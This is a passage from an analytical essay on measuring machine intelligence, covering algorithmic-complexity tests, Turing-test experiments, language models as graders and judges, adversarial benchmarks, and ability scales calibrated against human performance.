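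The time slot starts so small because the tester may know nothing about the agent's speed. It takes about 35 rounds to grow from a microsecond to a second, so a person would be unable to act in those rounds and would get a reward of 0 in each. These zeros count in the average, but they affect it less the longer the test runs. Another version of the test counts actions instead of seconds.

However, the score may fail to separate weak agents from strong ones. An agent that went from complexity 80 to 100 and back to 80 would have earned the same two rewards as the one in the example, so its average would also be 0.05, although it was coping with much harder environments. More generally, if the complexity settles at a level that suits the agent, its gains and losses must roughly cancel out, and the average reward approaches zero for weak and strong agents alike. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected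 the complexity to keep rising for any intelligent agent, since large environments contain simple patterns that it can exploit, but they left part of that argument to be confirmed. They also said that they did not intend the complexity level reached as a separate measure, though it looks more useful than the average reward.

### Twenty people and Q-learning

The first comparison of humans and a machine used a simplified version of the test, without the adaptive loop. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tested 20 people from a university department and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Every participant went through seven environments, each with three to nine cells connected by the available actions. Two figures called Good and Evil moved in a repeating pattern,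 leaving positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. Participants had 20 to 80 moves to discover which was which and stay close to Good.

The people earned a mean reward of 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506), and the number of cells had no significant effect either. The researchers also estimated complexity by compressing the pattern of Good and Evil's movements. Rewards fell as this estimate rose, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

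Twenty people are too few to establish that the two were equally good. The conditions also favoured the algorithm. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its settings on environments of the same kind and kept the best. The algorithm also started afresh in each environment, whereas people may have carried over mistaken ideas from the previous one.

But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not think these advantages explained everything. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that a test might work for humans or machines separately but fail to place them on the same scale, in which case it would not be universal. They suspected that the problem lay in the choice of environments. A distribution that favours short programs produces simple, repetitive patterns and leaves little room for social behaviour or building on earlier knowledge, where people might do better.

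This reading is sensible, but slightly awkward for a test without a human standard. The researchers rejected the scale because it disagreed with their own judgement of who was more intelligent. They might have had less reason to doubt the environments if the people had won easily. A test can leave humans out of the questions and the scoring and still depend on human judgement of whether its results make sense.

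A companion experiment in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) suggests another fault. It included an agent that moved towards Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell, and otherwise moved at random while trying to avoid Evil. In one eight-cell environment this agent earned almost 0.5, compared with about 0.63 for Q-learning after 10,000 steps. Over many environments, greater complexity clearly worsened Q-learning's performance but barely affected the simple agent's.

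An environment can thus be complex and still have an easy solution. In the 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo therefore argued that difficulty should depend on the complexity of the simplest policy that does acceptably well, instead of the complexity of the environment. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The distinction doesn't matter for a letter series, because the pattern is both the task and the solution.

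### Whose machine?

All these measures also depend on the reference machine. A programming language could use the one-bit program "0" to mean "reward the agent for pressing the left button". On a machine that runs this language, that environment has complexity 1 and half of the total weight, so a device that only ever presses left scores well. Another language could favour the right button. The constant that limits disagreement between machines does not solve this, because it matters most for the shortest programs, which carry most of the weight. Hernández-Orallo therefore wrote in 2014 that Legg and Hutter's weighting can yield virtually any measure of performance, depending on the choice of machine.

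In October 2026 he proposed using a language model. *Artificiality's First Exam* presents a new C-test in which the "program" is a description in ordinary words, and its length depends on the probability the model gives each word. A word with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10. The logarithm of the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in following the description replaces running time.

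One series begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. A list of the countries gets longer with each name, while the description "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" stays the same length however far the series goes. On the minimal machines of the original C-test, such a series would have looked almost random.

Because the tester starts from the pattern and derives the series, a weak model can set questions that a stronger one can't answer. This directly addresses the cognitive-judge problem, at least for this type of question. Hernández-Orallo used a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, as the reference machine and tested twelve language models. Success on a question had a rank correlation of −0.79 with its computed difficulty. For the strongest model, which he calls GPT5Sol, he could certify questions beyond its ability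 over a range of about 190 bits.

The models' ability scores correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many existing benchmarks. This figure is rough because it comes from at most twelve models, and a 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.9. A question can also be easier than its difficulty rating, because another language model searches for simpler descriptions of each series and can miss one.

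Hernández-Orallo contrasts his test with SuperARC, a recent test by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues that also bases difficulty on algorithmic complexity. SuperARC uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences and doesn't rule out alternative continuations. Its main finding was that language models asked for the pattern behind a sequence mostly returned the equivalent of an instruction to print it. Hernández-Orallo finds this unsurprising because copying out a short binary string may well be the shortest way to describe it.

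SuperARC treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination and uses binary strings to keep it out. The new C-test accepts such knowledge as part of the machine, which makes the questions richer but less independent of humans than Hernández-Orallo demanded in 2000. No person has to take the test to calibrate it, but "the kings and queens of England" counts as a simple description only because people have written so much about them. The scale would therefore be as poorly suited as an IQ test to an intelligent system that had learned from something other than human text.

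### From one number to several

Well before this return to letter series, Hernández-Orallo (2017) had reworked the theory at book length in *The Measure of All Minds*, which gives algorithmic information theory its own chapter in a part titled "The Algorithmic Confluence". The book takes the idea of "universal psychometrics" from the pilot, where Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had suggested the name for a discipline that would compare machines, people and other animals on general tasks. It also adopts the principle of calculating difficulty from the task and its solutions.

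This principle is hard to avoid in tests for machines. Psychologists can sample the human population, but there is no average machine, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo observed in 2012, and one can write a program that fails the easy questions and answers the difficult ones.

The book's other departure is to describe a system by several abilities instead of a single number. The 2014 note shows that a single number can hide differences even within one ability. Two agents can have the same area under their curves of success against difficulty, although one is better at easy tasks and the other at difficult ones. A tester can measure abilities separately by restricting the class of environments. For example, environments in which actions change the rewards but not the observations test prediction without planning, and mazes test navigation.

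## Experiments: how well machines judge and ability scales predict

None of the experiments relevant to Hernández-Orallo's two conditions implements Turing testing or adversarial testing exactly as he proposed. In most, the judge can't choose its questions or doesn't learn from its mistakes, and in some, people still make the final judgment. But the experiments show which parts of his proposal work and how good the human judges he wants to replace are.

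### People against language models

Hernández-Orallo cites 52% accuracy for people spotting GPT-3's news articles. The figure comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020). People who got articles from a deliberately bad model were right 86% of the time, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the lower figure. But the judges only read finished articles and couldn't ask questions.

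In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. The judges did worse than chance with GPT-4.5, choosing it as the person 73% of the time. They did better with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which they chose only 23% of the time.

GPT-4.5 scored 73% when its instructions told it to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, and 36% without this persona. The same model passed easily or failed clearly depending on a paragraph of instructions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the test measures the model's intelligence.

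A smaller experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), held the test in Finnish to make imitation harder. Judges played 36 games and gave 17 correct verdicts, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided. The researchers subtracted the wrong verdicts from the correct ones and divided by the number of games, which gave 0.03, where 0 means chance. Because this did not differ significantly from 0, they concluded that the model had passed. However, with so few games, a 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so the judges could have been much better than chance. Playing fewer games makes this criterion easier to pass, because a real difference from chance is then less likely to be statistically significant.

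### Machines that spot imitators

Li, Gauci and Groß gave Turing learning its name in an experiment with robots (*Turing Learning*, 2016). They mixed robots that followed a hidden rule with replicas that followed a guess at the rule. Small neural networks classified each robot as genuine or a replica from its movement. The researchers bred new generations from the networks that classified robots most accurately and the guesses whose replicas were most often classified as genuine.

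Turing learning accurately recovered the robots' rule, both in simulation and with physical robots. The researchers proved that a seemingly simpler method, minimising the difference between the paths of the robots and the replicas, could not recover it. Robots with the same rule take different paths because each reacts to the others around it.

This is good evidence that a machine judge can work without anyone telling it what to look for. As always in Turing learning, though, the researchers knew which robots were genuine, and the networks only observed the robots. In the same team's 2013 simulations, the judge could change the light that an artificial animal was reacting to, which is closer to asking a question.

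Rathi and colleagues tested language models as judges in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (2024). They gave transcripts of earlier Turing tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people who had not taken part, and asked whether the witness in each was human. Both the models and the people were less accurate than the original interrogators and did worse than chance overall. They judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the actual humans.

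The people who read transcripts had the same disadvantage as the models, which suggests that much of a judge's skill lies in choosing the next question. This supports Hernández-Orallo's demand for adaptive judges, but it doesn't show that a machine can be one, because the models in this experiment never asked a question and had no training in detecting imitators.

### Language models as graders

Most machine judges today grade answers. A language model receives an answer with instructions, and sometimes a reference solution, and returns a verdict. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers use these verdicts to compare models, filter training data and reward models during training.

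Machine judges are attractive mainly because they cost less than human ones. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on the decisions of European executives, relies on human evaluators and acknowledges the drawbacks. Another group of experts would produce different numbers, and anyone adding a newer model has to bring back the original experts. The researchers still preferred people for open-ended tasks. They tried only one model as a judge, and it did as badly as they expected from earlier work.

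Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgements with human ones in a collection called JUDGE-BENCH. The models were reliable on some tasks, but their agreement with people varied with the property they were judging, the expertise of the human judges, and whether a person or a model had written the text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers adopted models as judges before properly testing them.

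*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists some of their systematic errors, such as changing a verdict when the prompt is worded differently or favouring an answer because of its position. It proposes to measure the errors and correct for them. Suppose that a system is right with probability p, and that the judge passes a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. The share of answers that the judge passes is then

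q = t × p + f × (1 − p).

If a judge passes 90% of right answers (t) and 30% of wrong ones (f), a system that is right 60% of the time scores 66%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 60%. The judge shrinks the gap from 10 points to 6, but anyone who knows t and f can calculate the true figures. A judge that is more lenient toward one system than another causes a more serious problem. If it passed half of the weaker system's wrong answers because of their style, that system would score 70% and rank above the stronger one.

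### At most twice the data

Evaluators need some expert-marked answers to estimate t and f. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier: LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the Data*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a theorem about how much expert work a machine judge then saves.

In this analysis, experts mark a limited number of answers, while the judge can mark any number. Evaluators use the experts' marks to estimate the judge's bias and the judge's marks to reduce random error. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, they need only 1 − ρ² times as many expert marks as they would without the judge. The theorem shows that this fraction is at least a half when the judge is no more accurate than the system it is judging, so adding the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert marks.

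For example, if a system is right 90% of the time and a judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time, then in the best case the judge rejects every wrong answer and errs only by rejecting some right ones. Then ρ² is about 0.44, and the evaluators still need 56% of the expert marks. If the judge's verdicts were right 99% of the time, the evaluators would need about 10%. In the experiments of Dorner and colleagues, the savings were smaller than the theorem allows.

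This limit matters most for new systems, which may be better than any available judge. It is a problem for the condition that judges must improve along with the systems they test, because a judge that is only as good as the system it tests saves less than half of the expert work. But the limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is easier than finding it, since a weaker model's verdicts can then be right more often than the stronger model's answers.

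### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are very far from that favourable case, because it may take years to learn whether an idea was good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. A model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

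Even among the researchers, estimated agreement before the discussions was only 53%, barely better than chance. After the discussions, it rose to 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of these pairs. The margin of error was about 10 points either way, so this result may have been luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general benchmarks for AI agents. General progress in AI has evidently not made models much better at this kind of judging.

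One reader of *TASTE* objected that the human experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had used very little computation, so neither had given a considered opinion. *TASTE* can also show that a machine judge disagrees with experts but not which of them is wrong, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, as it would under any human standard.

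### An answer stands until someone refutes it

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method of accepting an answer unless someone can point to a checkable error. There may be no one available who can confirm that a 50-page proof is valid, but people can often check whether one step follows from the one before.

In one experiment, eight language models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in total. Each model also had to answer its own questions, and a question was discarded if any other model could show a flaw in it or in its answer. The seven other models then answered each question, and its author looked for errors in their answers. When the author and the answering model disagreed about an error, they could debate it for up to five turns each, and the uninvolved models voted. If the vote wasn't unanimous,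 people with a master's degree or doctorate decided, which took them about 90 hours in total.

The results give each model a strength β and each question a difficulty θ, without anyone rating the questions. The chance that an answer survives is

1 / (1 + e^−(β − θ)),

so a model has a 50% chance on a question that matches its strength and a 73% chance on one that is a point easier. The models' strengths had a rank correlation of 0.85 with their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. That is encouraging, though with eight models it says little more than that strong ones came out above weak ones.

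When models replaced the people who settled disputes, even GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight at answering, produced almost the same ranking. Using GPT-5.4 as an approximate source of truth, Marro and colleagues estimated that the models judged errors correctly 88–96% of the time, although the share of their own answers that were correct ranged from 16% to 99%. In this situation, a weak judge can avoid the limit of Dorner and colleagues.

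Some wrong answers still went unrefuted. Among pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question, about 4% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was at most 0.4% between the strongest models, which Marro and colleagues take as a sign that the problem shrinks as models improve. The low rate could also mean that strong models make the same mistakes, because two identical wrong answers don't contradict each other.

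This experiment comes closer to adversarial testing than any of the others, since machines ask the questions and find most of the errors. But the models wrote their questions in advance and did not adapt them to the model being tested. The difficulty of the questions is also limited, because a question is included only if the model that wrote it can answer it. A model far better than the rest would therefore face only questions that weaker models had already solved. The strengths are relative to the eight models in the experiment, whose average is set at zero, so they don't provide an absolute scale.

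### From scores to abilities

Hernández-Orallo has long distinguished task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does on a particular set of tasks, from ability-oriented evaluation, which estimates what it could do on others. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, with Hernández-Orallo as corresponding author, is the largest attempt at ability-oriented evaluation. A version appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

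They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand at levels from 0 to "5+". Eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes to read and complete. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

In a well-known puzzle from psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it? The question might rate 4 for modelling other minds, since answering it requires keeping track of Sally's false belief, and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A system with an ability of 2 in modelling minds would probably fail, however good it was at arithmetic. But it might succeed if it had memorised the story, which is why the researchers also rate how unusual each question is.

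The researchers estimate an ability by plotting a system's success against the level of demand and fitting an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the chance of success is 50%. At each level they count only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that failing a hard calculation isn't mistaken for not knowing chemistry. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

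This is a clear improvement on an average score. Ability estimates above 5 need more caution, because the battery contains few questions that hard. To make the curves come down, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point at level 20, where no questions exist and they assumed zero success, and gave it half of the total weight. The estimates for the strongest systems therefore depend heavily on that assumption.

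### Predicting success on new questions

The researchers also used the ratings to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer a given question correctly. They compared these predictions with those of two methods based on the question's text. The table gives each method's average AUROC, the chance that it assigns a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

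| Prediction based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings predict no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they are more reliable on unfamiliar ones, as one would hope of a measure of ability. Their reliability on unfamiliar tasks varies by system. For o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

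Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, reports that the predictions are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, and describes the tasks as unfamiliar. In the 2025 version, the predictions for these two models have an AUROC of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks and about 0.82 on new benchmarks. If the claim is based on these figures, the 88% is an AUROC for familiar tasks, not an accuracy for unfamiliar ones.

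### Who wrote the rubrics?

The scales only partly replace the human judge. The researchers wrote the rubrics themselves, revising them as they tried them out on people and models. Five of the researchers then checked 900 ratings, with three people checking each question. An index of agreement, for which 0.7 usually counts as good, averaged 0.83 among the checkers before they discussed their differences and 0.86 between their resulting consensus and GPT-4o. GPT-4o could therefore apply the rubrics much as the researchers did, though the evidence would be more convincing if the checkers had not been involved in the project.

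The letter series a, c, e, g is one of the level 1 examples in the rubric on learning and abstraction. In the C-test, a program would calculate its difficulty. For the rubric, people decided that it was very easy, and GPT-4o decides which other questions are like it.

The levels are also defined partly by human performance. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people would succeed at each level as at the one below. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) similarly defines levels for its own 18 capabilities, from demands that most adults could meet to those that only a small minority could. But its researchers set these levels by intuition and don't assume that level 4 means the same for memory as for understanding other minds.

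### Measuring in human feet

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues try to replace the rule of thumb with data. A question's level is −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in a hundred would answer correctly is at level 2.

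Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers took results from school assessments and reasoning tests and asked language models to estimate how everyone else would do. The prompt described the question, the people who had taken the test and how many of them had succeeded. To check the method, the researchers gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to predict the full sample's result.

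On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted result. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83. The language models therefore seem to have made the ranking of the questions worse on the more international of the two tests, which is not a good sign for a method meant to extrapolate to the whole world.

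The estimates show that the original levels were uneven. The estimated base was about 32 for the amount of work in a question and 5 for knowledge, but close to 1 for comprehension. A base of 1 means that people did no worse on questions with a higher rating, so the rating doesn't measure how hard people find a question.

In the preprint, Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors take a noticeably milder position than he did in 2020, writing "We do not argue that humans should not be used as a reference". Romero and colleagues compare their method to defining a unit of length by the average human foot, which can then be used to measure anything. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but a foot is only a unit, and people's judgments don't determine which of two tables is longer. Where the rubric and the human results disagree, as they do for comprehension, the researchers suggest moving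 the levels, so people would help decide what counts as difficult as well as how large the units are.

The size of the human population also limits a scale defined by human results in this way. With about 8 billion people alive, a question that only one of them could answer would be at about level 10 if the base is 10, and at about 6.6 if it is 32. Testers can write harder questions and assign them higher levels, but they would have no human results to measure how far apart those levels are.
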